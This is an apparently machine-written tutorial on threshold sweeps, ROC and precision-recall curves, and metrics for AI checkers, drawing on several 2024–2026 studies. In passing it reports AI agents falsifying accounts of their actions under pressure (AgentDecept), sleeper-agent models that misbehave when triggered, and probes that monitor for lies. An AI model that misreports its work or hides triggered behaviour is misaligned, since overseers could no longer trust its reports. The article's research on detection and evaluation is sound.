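# Operating curves and threshold sweeps for reporting the performance of classifiers and verifiers

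## What a threshold does to a checker's score

An operating curve is a graph of how a classifier's mistakes change as its cut-off for a positive decision moves. A threshold sweep produces the data for the graph by counting the right and wrong decisions at each possible cut-off. Medical testing has long relied on both. People also use them to evaluate programs that check the output of AI systems, such as verifiers that look for mistakes in proofs, tools that look for invented references, and detectors that look for lies. These programs are all checkers. They take a case and return a score, which is higher the more the case looks like what the checker is meant to catch.

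Some checkers output a score directly. For example, a probe, a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, usually outputs a probability. A language model acting as a judge often gives only a verdict, so someone has to construct a score. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, describe the common way to do this for mathematical proofs, which is to ask the model for many independent judgments of the same proof and use the share of "reject" votes as the score. If 48 of 64 judgments are "reject", the proof's score is 0.75.

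To turn a checker's score into a decision, someone has to pick a threshold and flag every case that scores at or above it. Several familiar rules set a threshold implicitly. If the score is the share of n judges who object, "reject if any judge objects" sets the threshold at 1/n, and "reject only if all judges object" sets it at 1.

### Four counts and four rates

A *positive* is a case that the checker should catch, such as a wrong proof, a fabricated citation, or a lie. The word "positive" doesn't imply approval. A *negative* is a case that the checker should leave alone. Once a threshold is set, every case falls into one of four cells.

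| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Negative | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Four rates follow from these counts. Each field has its own names for them.

| Rate | Formula | Meaning | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of positives that the checker flags | true positive rate, sensitivity, detection rate, hit rate |
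| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of negatives that the checker flags | false alarm rate, 1 − specificity |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of flagged cases that are positives | positive predictive value |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all cases | share of positives among all cases | prevalence |

Ten cases are enough to see the rates move. Suppose a checker has scored four positives (P) and six negatives (N) as follows.

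| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | P | P | N | P | N | N | P | N | N | N |

At a threshold of 0.75, the checker flags the three cases on the left, two of them correctly. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 makes it flag seven cases.

| Threshold | TP | FP | FN | TN | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
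|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2/4 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 0.35 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4/4 | 3/6 | 4/7 |

Both rows use the same checker and the same scores. The lower threshold catches the two positives that the higher one missed, but it also adds two false alarms. Lowering a threshold can only add flags, so it can't reduce recall or the false positive rate. Precision, however, can rise or fall. It drops to 4/7 at 0.35, but a threshold of 0.65 would have raised it to 3/4.

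Papers differ on which class counts as positive, which makes results easy to misread. Nie and colleagues treat a *valid* proof as the positive because their users hope to find valid proofs. Their "true negative rate" is the share of invalid proofs that the verifier rejects, which is recall in the terms above. Their "false negative rate" is the share of valid proofs that it rejects, which is the false positive rate above. Their stated aim is to maximise the true negative rate while holding the false negative rate low, which means catching as many invalid proofs as possible while rejecting few valid ones.

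### The two curves

The recall and false positive rate at one threshold form an operating point. The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve plots the operating points for all thresholds, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical. The ten-case checker's two thresholds give the points (1/6, 1/2) and (1/2, 1), and a full sweep adds the others. A perfect checker would reach the top left corner by flagging every positive and no negatives. Scores unrelated to the truth give points near the diagonal, where the checker flags positives and negatives at the same rate. The precision-recall curve comes from the same sweep, with recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical, so the two thresholds give (1/2, 2/3) and (1, 4/7). People often reduce either curve to the area under it, but the area doesn't show which thresholds do well.

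The ROC curve's name comes from radio engineering. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) asked how an observer should decide whether a voltage is noise alone or a signal plus noise, and graphed the chance of a hit against the chance of a false alarm. Huijzer.xyz's *The history of the ROC curve* (2024) traced the name to reports from 1953 and found no evidence for the many accounts that place the curve in wartime radar rooms.

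Psychologists took up the same theory to study perception and memory. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, an article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, compares two imaginary people who try to tell faces they have studied from new ones. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new. The other recognises 98% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" half of the new. On the standard model, in which memory strength follows a bell curve for each kind of face, their memories are equally good, because the two bell curves lie two standard deviations apart for both people. They differ only in how strong a memory has to be before they say yes, so their results are two points on the same ROC curve.

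Changing a checker's threshold also moves the operating point along its curve, and only a better score moves the curve itself. Nie and colleagues showed both effects using a single language model, gpt-oss-120b, on Putnam100, a benchmark of competition mathematics. They allowed each method to reject at most 5% of the valid proofs. A plain verdict from the model had no usable setting within that limit, so the only option was to pass every proof, for a recall of zero. Scoring each proof by its share of reject votes gave them a threshold to adjust and raised recall to 38.4%. Their own method, OSVERIFY, has the model propose specific errors and then judge whether each one is real and serious. It reached 70.4% recall under the same limit, which no adjustment of the voting threshold could have achieved.

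### Why precision depends on the base rate

Replacing each negative in the same ten cases with ten copies gives four positives and sixty negatives. At threshold 0.75, the checker still flags two of the four positives and one in six negatives (ten of sixty), but its precision falls from 2/3 to 2/12.

Recall involves only positives and the false positive rate involves only negatives, so the proportion in which the two classes are mixed cannot affect either. Precision has both classes in its denominator. Write $b$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false positive rate. Out of $N$ cases, $bN$ are positives and the checker flags $rbN$ of them. The other $(1-b)N$ are negatives and it flags $f(1-b)N$ of those. The $N$ cancels:

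$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-b}{b}\cdot\frac{f}{r}}$$

The right-hand form is more useful for quick judgments because the two rates appear only as the ratio $f/r$, multiplied by the odds against a positive. At a base rate of 2%, those odds are 49 to 1, so recall must be at least 49 times the false positive rate for half of the flags to be correct. A checker with 90% recall meets that requirement only if it flags fewer than one negative in fifty.

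Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) met this problem in *HALLMARK*, which tests tools that look for fabricated references in scientific papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best ratio of recall (0.476) to false positive rate (0.050) among the general-purpose language models and the simple database lookup that they ranked. Fabricated references made up 54.2% of the benchmark's development set, and at that base rate the formula gives a precision of about 92%. Kim and colleagues put the share in real submissions at around 2%, where the same two rates give a precision of about 16%, or roughly five false accusations for every correct one. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 91% of the fabricated references but also 70% of the genuine ones, so at a 2% share only about one in 39 of its flags would be correct.

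Since only the ratio matters, a change in base rate cannot change which of two checkers has higher precision, but it can easily make a usable checker unusable.

The formula also applies to the cases a verifier accepts, with the two classes swapped. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a paper on how to divide computing effort when verifiers make mistakes, uses it as an upper limit on the share of accepted answers that are right. In one constructed example, 40% of answers are correct and the verifier accepts 90% of those. A single call also accepts 47% of the wrong answers, so 56.1% of accepted answers are right. Majority voting over many calls lowers that share to 50% in this example, because most of the wrong answers get past most of the calls, which raises the acceptance of wrong answers to 60%.

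This arithmetic assumes that the positives and negatives change only in number, not in kind. Copying the six negatives met that assumption, but real data often does not. When Kim and colleagues moved to papers from 2024 and 2025 to test checkers beyond their training cutoffs, GPT-5.1's false positive rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9%. The genuine references differed in kind from those on which they had first measured the rate, so no correction for the base rate could have predicted the change.

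### Sending cases to someone else

Few people would let a checker with 16% precision act alone. The usual remedy is to escalate flagged or uncertain cases to a more expensive judge, typically a human or a stronger model. Kim and colleagues argue that a human must look at every flagged citation, because a flag accuses a named author. The threshold then determines how much work the reviewers get.

If a conference had 10,000 references to check, 200 of them fabricated, Gemini 2.5 Pro would flag about 585 references and catch 95 of the fabrications, at the rates Kim and colleagues measured. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a recall of 0.916 and a false positive rate of 0.161, would flag about 1,760 and catch 183. Each additional catch would require about 13 more checks, which may be manageable for a venue with plenty of volunteers but not for one with three. These are two different models, but lowering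 the threshold on a single checker presents the same kind of choice, and the scores alone are not enough to decide it.

Experts who look for new mathematics face the reverse arrangement. In the setting that Nie and colleagues study, the verifier discards the proofs it flags and the expert reads whatever remains. False positives are then valid proofs that nobody ever sees, and missed positives are what fills the expert's day. In the notation above, with $b$ as the share of invalid proofs, the expert reads

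$$1 + \frac{b\,(1-r)}{(1-b)\,(1-f)}$$

proofs for each valid one found. If one candidate in ten were valid, an expert without a verifier would read ten. With 5% of the valid proofs wrongly rejected, the recall that voting reached on Putnam100 would bring this down to 6.8, and the recall of OSVERIFY to 3.8.

A checker can also act on the clear cases by itself and escalate only the doubtful ones. This takes two cut-offs on a score, or a checker with three possible answers. Kim and colleagues built a cascade in which a rule-based tool looks up each reference in databases, returns "verified", "hallucinated" or "uncertain", and passes only the uncertain references to a language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, recall was 0.990 at a false positive rate of 0.037. However, they developed the rule-based tool alongside the benchmark, and present these figures as an upper bound.

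In each of these arrangements, the operating point determines how many cases reach the expensive judge and which mistakes nobody will catch. If no one chooses a threshold, the default applies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detectors that read a language model's internal states, reports recall at a probability threshold of 0.5. That threshold is reasonable for studying how models represent different types of lie, but the paper acknowledges that a deployed detector would need a strict limit on false positives, and it leaves the trade-off at such limits to future work. An operator who copied the 0.5 threshold could learn from the recall figure what share of lies the detector caught in the study, but not how many honest answers it would flag.

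## Why a single figure does not describe a checker

Evaluations of classifiers usually lead with one number. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to record how 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences measured their binary classifiers. Accuracy was the most common choice at the machine learning and fairness conferences, followed by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). At the health conference, AUROC was the most common, and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) was also common. Papers on checkers often add F1, which combines precision and recall. Two checkers with the same score on any of these metrics can still behave very differently in use.

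### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a checker gets right, either by flagging a positive or by leaving a negative alone. When positives are rare, a checker can reach high accuracy by never flagging anything. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) give this weakness as a reason to avoid the measure. In the earlier example of 10,000 references, 200 of them fabricated, a checker that flags nothing is right 98% of the time. At the rates that Kim and colleagues measured, Gemini 2.5 Pro would be right about 94% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 84%. Ranking the three by how many fabrications they catch reverses the order. On the benchmark, where more than half of the references are fabricated, Sonnet's accuracy is about 88% and Gemini's about 69%, so accuracy would favor Sonnet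 on the benchmark and Gemini on the real task.

Accuracy can also stay the same while a checker becomes less useful. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, describe a classifier with 60% recall and a 40% false positive rate. Its accuracy is 60% whether positives make up half or a quarter of the cases, but its precision falls from 60% to 33%.

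Both problems arise because accuracy counts every mistake the same. Flores and colleagues prove that ranking classifiers by accuracy is equivalent to ranking them by the total harm their mistakes cause, assuming that a false alarm is exactly as harmful as a miss. In prostate cancer screening, one of their examples, a miss may lead to death, and few people would equate that with a false alarm that may lead to unnecessary treatment and erectile dysfunction. An editor likewise has little reason to equate a false accusation against an author with a fabricated reference that slips into print.

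Accuracy also depends on a threshold that the reader may never see. At 0.5, the ten-case checker from the previous section flags six cases, three of them positives, and is right on six of the ten. If all its scores are halved, the cases keep their order and both operating curves stay the same, but no score reaches 0.5. The checker then flags nothing and is still right on six of the ten.

### F1

F1 would at least register that change. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out to

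$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

and it falls from 0.6 to 0 when the scores are halved. That is still an odd result, since the checker separates positives from negatives exactly as well as before. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) states the general point: two classifiers can have identical curves and different accuracies or F-scores. An F1 reported without its threshold mixes how well the scores rank the cases with where someone happened to cut them. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classifying rare cases, had to invent a cut because most of the methods it compares don't come with one. On credit card data with 0.17% fraud, it flags the top 0.17% of transactions. The rule is fair to all the methods, but it uses a base rate that a bank would have to estimate, and a different rule would give different F1 values for the same scores.

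The F1 formula leaves out true negatives, so F1 depends on which class is called positive, as *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) notes. At a threshold of 0.75, the ten-case checker has an F1 of 0.57. If the negative class is treated as the positive one, the same decisions give an F1 of 0.77. Papers on proof verifiers differ on whether valid or invalid proofs are the positive class, so their F1 values aren't comparable until someone recomputes them with the same positive class.

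The base rate is a bigger problem in practice. HALLMARK has 2,526 references covering 14 kinds of fabrication, and most of the fabrications were made by altering real references or prompting a language model. A test needs enough examples of each kind to measure how well a checker detects it, so fabrications are far more common in HALLMARK than in real submissions. The table below shows F1 for two of the models alongside the results they would have at a 2% base rate.

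| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.476 | 0.911 |
| False positive rate | 0.050 | 0.702 |
| F1 on the benchmark | 0.627 | 0.727 |
| Correct flags per 10,000 references | 95 | 182 |
| False flags per 10,000 references | 490 | 6,880 |
| Precision at a 2% base rate | 16% | under 3% |
| F1 at a 2% base rate | 0.24 | 0.05 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 has a higher F1 than Gemini on the benchmark, but an editor who chose it for that reason would have to look at about 7,000 references out of 10,000. A program that flagged every reference would get an F1 of 0.70 on the benchmark's development set, above Gemini's 0.627. Kim and colleagues, who are aware of this problem, compare tools on recall and false positive rate, and use F1 only among results from the same set of references. They also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four counts, and Gemini scores higher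 on it (0.473 against 0.268).

### AUROC

AUROC avoids both difficulties because it needs no threshold and is computed only from recall and the false positive rate, which don't depend on the base rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, according to course notes from EPFL, a Swiss technical university. The ten cases form 4 × 6 = 24 positive-negative pairs, and the checker orders 20 of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

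The area under the ROC curve is the average recall over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, weighted equally. Half of the weight is on rates above 50%, where almost nobody would run a checker.

Two invented checkers, A and B, show how much this can matter. Checker A gives half of the positives higher scores than any negative and guesses on everything else. Its ROC curve starts at a recall of 0.5 and climbs in a straight line to the top right corner. Checker B gives every positive a score in the upper half of the negatives' range. Its curve rises in a straight line from the origin and reaches full recall at a false positive rate of 0.5. The area under each curve is 0.75.

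| False positive rate | Recall of A | Recall of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 2% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 10% |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 75% | 100% |

A is better for anyone who can tolerate only a few false alarms. At a 2% base rate and a false positive rate of 1%, half of A's flags are correct, compared with about one in 26 of B's. But someone who must catch every positive is better off with B, because they can clear half of the negatives without reviewing them, while with A they would have to review everything. The two curves cross at a false positive rate of one third, and an average over the whole range can't show that they cross.

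Real checkers with excellent AUROCs can have the same weakness at the strict end. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents everyday tasks, such as returning an online order, under pressures that might lead them to misreport what they had done. A judge model compared each agent's report with the record of its actions. The researchers then replayed the runs through an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a probe on its activations to detect falsification, meaning an explicit claim that the record contradicts. The probe scores each token (roughly, each word) the agent wrote, and the highest score is the run's score.

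On 37 runs with falsification and 295 without, the probe had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 7 of the 37 falsifying runs (18.9%). At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught all of them. A reader could not tell from the AUROC alone that recall rises fivefold as the false positive rate goes from 1% to 5%. A combined detector, which also covers concealment and evasive wording, had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 7, 14 and 29 of 39 runs at the same three false positive rates.

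Even these figures overstate how well the detector would perform in use, because Zhang and colleagues count false positives per turn and recall per run. A turn is one step of the agent's work, and runs on the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent across turns, a rate of 1% per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 15% of honest 16-turn runs, and a rate of 5% would do so in more than half. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower those shares, but an operator who reviews every flagged run in full would probably still review more than 1% of the honest runs, even at the 1% rate.

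HALLMARK shows even more plainly that AUROC leaves out what a buyer needs. Three of the models Kim and colleagues tested have an AUROC of 0.74.

| | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate | Correct flags per 10,000 | False flags per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.739 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 100 | 980 |
| Mistral Large | 0.744 | 0.716 | 0.250 | 143 | 2,450 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.741 | 0.896 | 0.623 | 179 | 6,105 |

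The last two columns again assume a 2% base rate. Much of the difference may come from how readily each model returns a verdict of "hallucinated". AUROC excludes this tendency by design, but the tendency matters to a venue that uses the verdicts without adjustment.

### What privacy researchers changed

Researchers who study privacy attacks had the same problem and changed how they evaluate attacks. A membership inference attack is a classifier that guesses whether a particular record was in a model's training data, so the positives are the records that were. Researchers used to judge these attacks by AUROC, or by accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members.

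In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) used a thought experiment to object to judging attacks by accuracy alone. One attack identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and tosses a coin for the rest. Another is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same accuracy, but the first seriously breaches some people's privacy and the second is useless.

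They then showed that a standard attack was closer to the useless kind. It guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's error on it is low. Against an image classifier it was right 60% of the time, but among the 1% of records it was most confident had been in the training data, it was right only 48% of the time. At a false positive rate of 0.1% its recall was zero, and it did no better than chance at any false positive rate below 20%. Its overall accuracy reached 60% because it was very good at recognising records that had *not* been in the training data.

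Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting recall at a fixed, very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, together with the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes. On ordinary axes, false positive rates below 1% occupy only the leftmost hundredth of the graph. Logarithmic axes give the range from 0.1% to 1% as much space as the range from 10% to 100%. By this standard, most earlier attacks performed poorly, and one with an accuracy of 53.5% beat another with 59.5%. The new attack they designed for low false positive rates had about ten times the recall of earlier attacks at those rates.

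Later papers have followed this recommendation. *LeakBoost* (2026), which presents a newer attack, leads with recall at low false positive rates and gives AUROC only for reference. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) calls a logarithmic ROC curve the best way to analyse an attack.

Alex Rozenshteyn, who has a background in differential privacy, asked AI alignment researchers to do the same in a forum post, *PSA*. It responded to an Anthropic blog post about classifiers that detect "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. The classifiers' AUROCs were between about 97% and 99%, too close together to be very informative, so the blog post also included graphs that zoomed in on false positive rates up to 5%. Rozenshteyn could estimate recall from these graphs at a false positive rate of 1% but not at 0.1%, which would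 make it hard for anyone with a better classifier to prove it was better. *PSA* asks for recall at false positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and a ROC curve with both axes logarithmic. The Anthropic researchers agreed, and replied with their main graph redrawn on logarithmic axes and a table of recall at the three rates.

The argument does not fully apply to safety monitoring. A privacy attacker needs only a few certain records and can miss most of the others, while the operator of a lie detector may care a great deal about misses. The operator looks at low false positive rates because of workload. A million honest transcripts a day produce 10,000 false alarms at a rate of 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%, and somebody has to deal with them. Where reviewers have time to spare or a miss would be disastrous, performance at false positive rates of 5% or 20% may matter more. Kim and colleagues make the same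 point about citation checkers, saying that even DeepSeek-V3.2 could be the right choice if missing a fabrication is far worse than checking extra flags.

### Partial AUC

Partial AUC, the area under the ROC curve up to a stated false positive rate, is a compromise between one point and the whole curve. For the two invented checkers and a limit of 10%, dividing the area by the limit gives an average recall of 52.5% for A and 10% for B. Many papers then apply McClish's correction, which rescales the area so that guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect checker scores 1, giving 0.75 for A and 0.53 for B.

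Richardson and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated classifiers, one good at the top of its ranking and the other good further down. The full AUROC did not distinguish them, but the partial AUC up to 10% did, and it was the same whether positives made up 1% or half of the cases. *LeakBoost* uses partial AUC alongside recall at fixed rates because an average over a range is steadier than a value at a single point.

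*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a guidance paper, argues that using only part of the curve destroys the intuitive meaning of AUROC. That seems right. An operator can do little with a corrected partial AUC of 0.75, and would find recall at a stated false positive rate easier to act on. Partial AUC is more useful for choosing between versions of a checker during development, provided the developer sets the limit before seeing the curves.

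### The dispute over AUPRC

When positives are rare, the usual advice is to replace AUROC with AUPRC. This advice generally goes back to a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, and Richardson and colleagues trace it to an aside there that ROC curves can look too optimistic when one class is much larger than the other. Davis and Goadrich also proved that every point on a ROC curve corresponds to one point on the precision-recall curve for the same data, except where recall is zero. They further proved that if one checker's ROC curve is nowhere below another's, its precision-recall curve is nowhere below the other's either.

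Saito and Rehmsmeier gave the fullest argument for precision-recall plots. A false positive rate of 5% looks small on a ROC plot, and a reader easily forgets how many false alarms it means when negatives are plentiful. A precision-recall plot makes those false alarms visible. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) gives the same reason for looking beyond AUROC.

The two invented checkers support this side of the argument, since they have the same AUROC but different AUPRCs. At a base rate of 50%, A has an AUPRC of 0.82 and B has 0.67. At 2%, the values are 0.53 and 0.04. A is the better choice for an operator with little tolerance for false alarms, and its AUPRC is higher by a wide margin.

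McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, set out to refute the advice. Their first theorem puts both areas in the same form. Take each positive in turn and set the threshold at its score. Let $f$ be the false positive rate at that threshold, $q$ the share of all cases that the checker flags there, and $b$ the base rate. Then, averaging over the positives,

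$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \text{mean}(f), \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-b)\,\text{mean}\!\left(\frac{f}{q}\right)$$

The only difference that depends on the checker is the division by $q$. Near the top of the ranking, the checker has flagged few cases, so $q$ is small and a false positive counts much more than it does further down, where $q$ is large.

Their second theorem describes how this affects improvements. Suppose a negative ranks just above a positive, and a fix to the checker swaps them. AUROC rises by the same amount wherever the pair is in the ranking, but AUPRC rises more if the pair is near the top. The ten-case checker has two such pairs, one at scores 0.80 and 0.70 and one at 0.50 and 0.40.

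| | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Upper pair swapped | 0.875 | 0.893 |
| Lower pair swapped | 0.875 | 0.854 |

(AUPRC here is average precision, the usual approximation, which averages the precision at each positive's score.)

Whether the upper pair should count for more depends on what the checker is for. A chemist who can test only a handful of molecules cares about the top of the list, and McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC for that kind of work. A clinic screening for cancer sets a low threshold to miss as few cases as possible, so the lower pair matters more, however rare the cancer is. Such a clinic should prefer Checker B, which has an AUPRC of 0.04.

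The paper's conclusion that rarity is irrelevant is slightly too strong. Rarity doesn't determine which mistakes matter, but it does affect how heavily AUPRC weights the top of the ranking, because with few positives $q$ consists almost entirely of false alarms except at the strictest thresholds. That is why the gap between A and B grew so much when the base rate fell to 2%. This doesn't undermine the paper's central claim that rare positives alone are no reason to prefer AUPRC but the harm from false alarms may be.

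A third theorem concerns cases from two groups with different base rates. If the scores are accurate probabilities for the group with the lower base rate, and positives there are rare enough, the single correction that would raise AUPRC the most is almost certainly in the group with the higher base rate. McDermott and colleagues simulated this with base rates of 5% and 1%. When they repeatedly picked the best of several random changes by AUPRC, the checker got worse on the group with the 1% base rate, whereas picking by AUROC improved it on both groups. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups' base rates were close, and the effect grew as the base rates moved apart. A developer who tunes a citation checker by AUPRC on submissions from two fields could similarly end up with a tool that works mainly for the field with more fabrications.

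They also searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that AUPRC is better when classes are unbalanced, and found it in 424. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most common citation was Davis and Goadrich, who argued for looking at the precision-recall *curve* but did not say that the area under it was the better summary.

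Others reached similar conclusions at about the same time. Richardson and colleagues simulated classifiers on 10,000 cases with positives at 1%, 10% and 50%. AUROC stayed the same while AUPRC changed a great deal, and neither subtracting the base rate nor dividing by it made the AUPRC values comparable. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* adds that AUPRC tends to be lower than AUROC for rare positives because the two measure different things, so the gap is not evidence that AUROC is inflated. The older advice persists, though. *VAE-Inf*, published two years after the refutation, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the view that AUPRC is more informative than AUROC.

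Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that people misread ROC plots, and nothing in the theorems contradicts them. But their remedy works only if the test data has the same base rate as the data the checker will be used on. A random checker's AUPRC equals the base rate, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance on a balanced benchmark but far better than chance when one case in a hundred is positive. On a benchmark like HALLMARK, where more than half of the cases are positive, AUPRC would be a poor guide to precision on real submissions. It is safer to calculate precision from recall, the false positive rate and an assumed base rate, and a reader who disagrees with the assumption can recalculate it with a different one.

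### When a single figure is enough

Someone developing a general-purpose lie detector may have to choose one of forty versions without knowing who will use it, how common lies will be or how much harm a false alarm will do. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC here because correcting any misranked pair raises it by the same amount, so the metric doesn't depend on a guess about how the detector will be used. Researchers can also use AUROC to compare results from test sets with different base rates, as long as the cases are otherwise alike.

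A single figure is safest when the curves don't cross. If one checker has at least the recall of another at every false positive rate, it is at least as good for any use, and AUROC and AUPRC will give the same ranking. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) calls this the only objective ranking of ROC curves. When curves do cross, the two areas can rank the checkers differently, and *Resolving power* (2023) notes that AUPRC then favors the checker that does better at low false positive rates. A large gap in AUROC can also be enough to choose between two checkers without seeing their curves. Among the models Kim and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has an AUROC of 0.927 and DeepSeek-V3.2 has 0.609. Their recall is nearly the same, but DeepSeek wrongly flags more than four times as many genuine references.

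Flores and colleagues are more critical of AUROC. They accept it where a fixed number of cases will get attention, as with beds in an intensive care unit, but the number isn't yet known. Many escalation systems work like that, with reviewers taking as many of the top-scoring cases as they have time for. For settings where each case gets its own decision, they cite an objection the statistician David Hand raised in 2009. AUROC can be written as an average loss over many possible trade-offs between false alarms and misses, but the checker's own scores determine the weight of each trade-off. Comparing two checkers by AUROC therefore means judging them under different assumptions about how bad a false alarm is.

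Flores and colleagues prefer the Brier score as a single figure. It is the average squared difference between the score, read as a probability, and the truth, coded as 1 or 0. It averages the loss from mistakes over all trade-offs, with the same equal weighting for every checker. Because no clinician would consider the most extreme trade-offs, they also derive a version limited to a plausible range, such as thresholds between 5% and 20%. For a threshold that is already known, they recommend net benefit, which subtracts false alarms from catches after multiplying the false alarms by a stated weight. The Brier score requires scores that can be treated as probabilities, which may not be true of a share of reject votes or the highest token score in a long transcript.

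*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* goes further in defending summaries, reporting from experience that plots of either curve add no useful information to them. That may be true for medical risk models whose users look mainly at the probabilities, but it isn't for the falsification probe in *AgentDecept*, which catches 7 runs at a threshold with a 1% false positive rate and 37 at one with a 5% rate.

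## Preparing the labelled cases and the scores

A threshold sweep starts from a list of cases, each with a label and a score. Whoever makes the list has to decide what counts as a positive, how much text makes up one case, where the negatives come from, how to check the labels, and how to turn a language model's answer into a number. Any of these choices can move the curve by more than the difference between two competing checkers. Settling them before seeing results is safest, because most of the options can be reasonably defended, and the one that gives the better curve will tend to seem most convincing.

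### Deciding what counts as a positive

A fabricated reference is harder to define than it sounds, because four of the 14 types in HALLMARK cite a real work but describe it wrongly. They name the wrong conference, present a preprint as a conference paper, omit some authors, or give a preprint the wrong venue and year. These four types account for 139 of the 519 positives in the benchmark's test set.

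Conferences don't agree on whether such references are hallucinations. According to Kim and colleagues, ICML's 2026 instructions count a reference as hallucinated only if no document with a similar title can be found, so a real paper cited with the wrong venue doesn't count. ICLR's account of its 2026 screening groups nonexistent works with badly garbled references. ACL lists hallucinated references as grounds for rejection but doesn't define them.

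Kim and colleagues therefore scored 20 checkers in three ways, counting the four types as positives, leaving them out, and counting them as negatives. The table shows the results for their rule-based tool, bibtex-updater, alone and in the cascade that passes its uncertain cases to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| | Cascade | bibtex-updater alone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 139 misdescribed works flagged | 99% | 60% |
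| Matthews correlation, as positives | 0.941 | 0.738 |
| Matthews correlation, left out | 0.936 | 0.845 |
| Matthews correlation, as negatives | 0.668 | 0.688 |
| False positive rate, as positives | 5.8% | 8.0% |
| False positive rate, as negatives | 35% | 24% |

(The last row follows from adding the 139 works to the test set's 312 genuine references.)

Counting the misdescribed works as negatives changed the rank of 16 of the 20 checkers. The cascade lost first place because it flags nearly all of these works. Those flags are useful in a copy-editing tool, but in a tool for detecting invented papers they would be false accusations.

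The same problem arises for proof verifiers when a proof has small gaps that a competent reader could fill. Nie and colleagues point out that the same error may be acceptable in a proof sketch but cause a serious accident in production. What counts as an error has to depend on what someone will do with a flag. Recording the type of each error, as HALLMARK does, at least lets a reader with a different purpose regroup the cases and recompute the curve.

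### Fixing the unit of decision

A case can be a token, a message, a turn or an agent's whole run. The natural choice is whatever a reviewer will open when the checker raises a flag. Recall and the false positive rate must both use that unit. The probe results in *AgentDecept* break this rule by measuring false positives per turn and recall per run. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to reproduce the published recall of a well-known lie detector and found that a similar mix-up between tokens and whole messages had inflated it.

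A checker that scores pieces smaller than the unit needs a rule for combining their scores. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Averaging the scores of all the tokens works on short prompts, but a 100-token attack inside a 10,000-token document makes up only 1% of the tokens being averaged. They got better results on long inputs with probes that take the highest score anywhere in the text.

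Taking the maximum score also has a weakness, because the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the text, just as it does with the number of turns in a run. A test set with only short negatives would hide this.

Units can also be too large. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, used a language model to filter out false alarms from a scanner that looks for security holes in websites. The scanner grouped 91 detections into about 30 alerts. With one verdict per alert, the model has to keep or discard the whole group, so if an alert contains three real holes and two false ones, it must either keep the two false ones or lose the three real ones. Judging each detection separately can reproduce any result of the grouped approach, by giving every detection in a group the same verdict, and can also produce results that the grouped approach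 can't.

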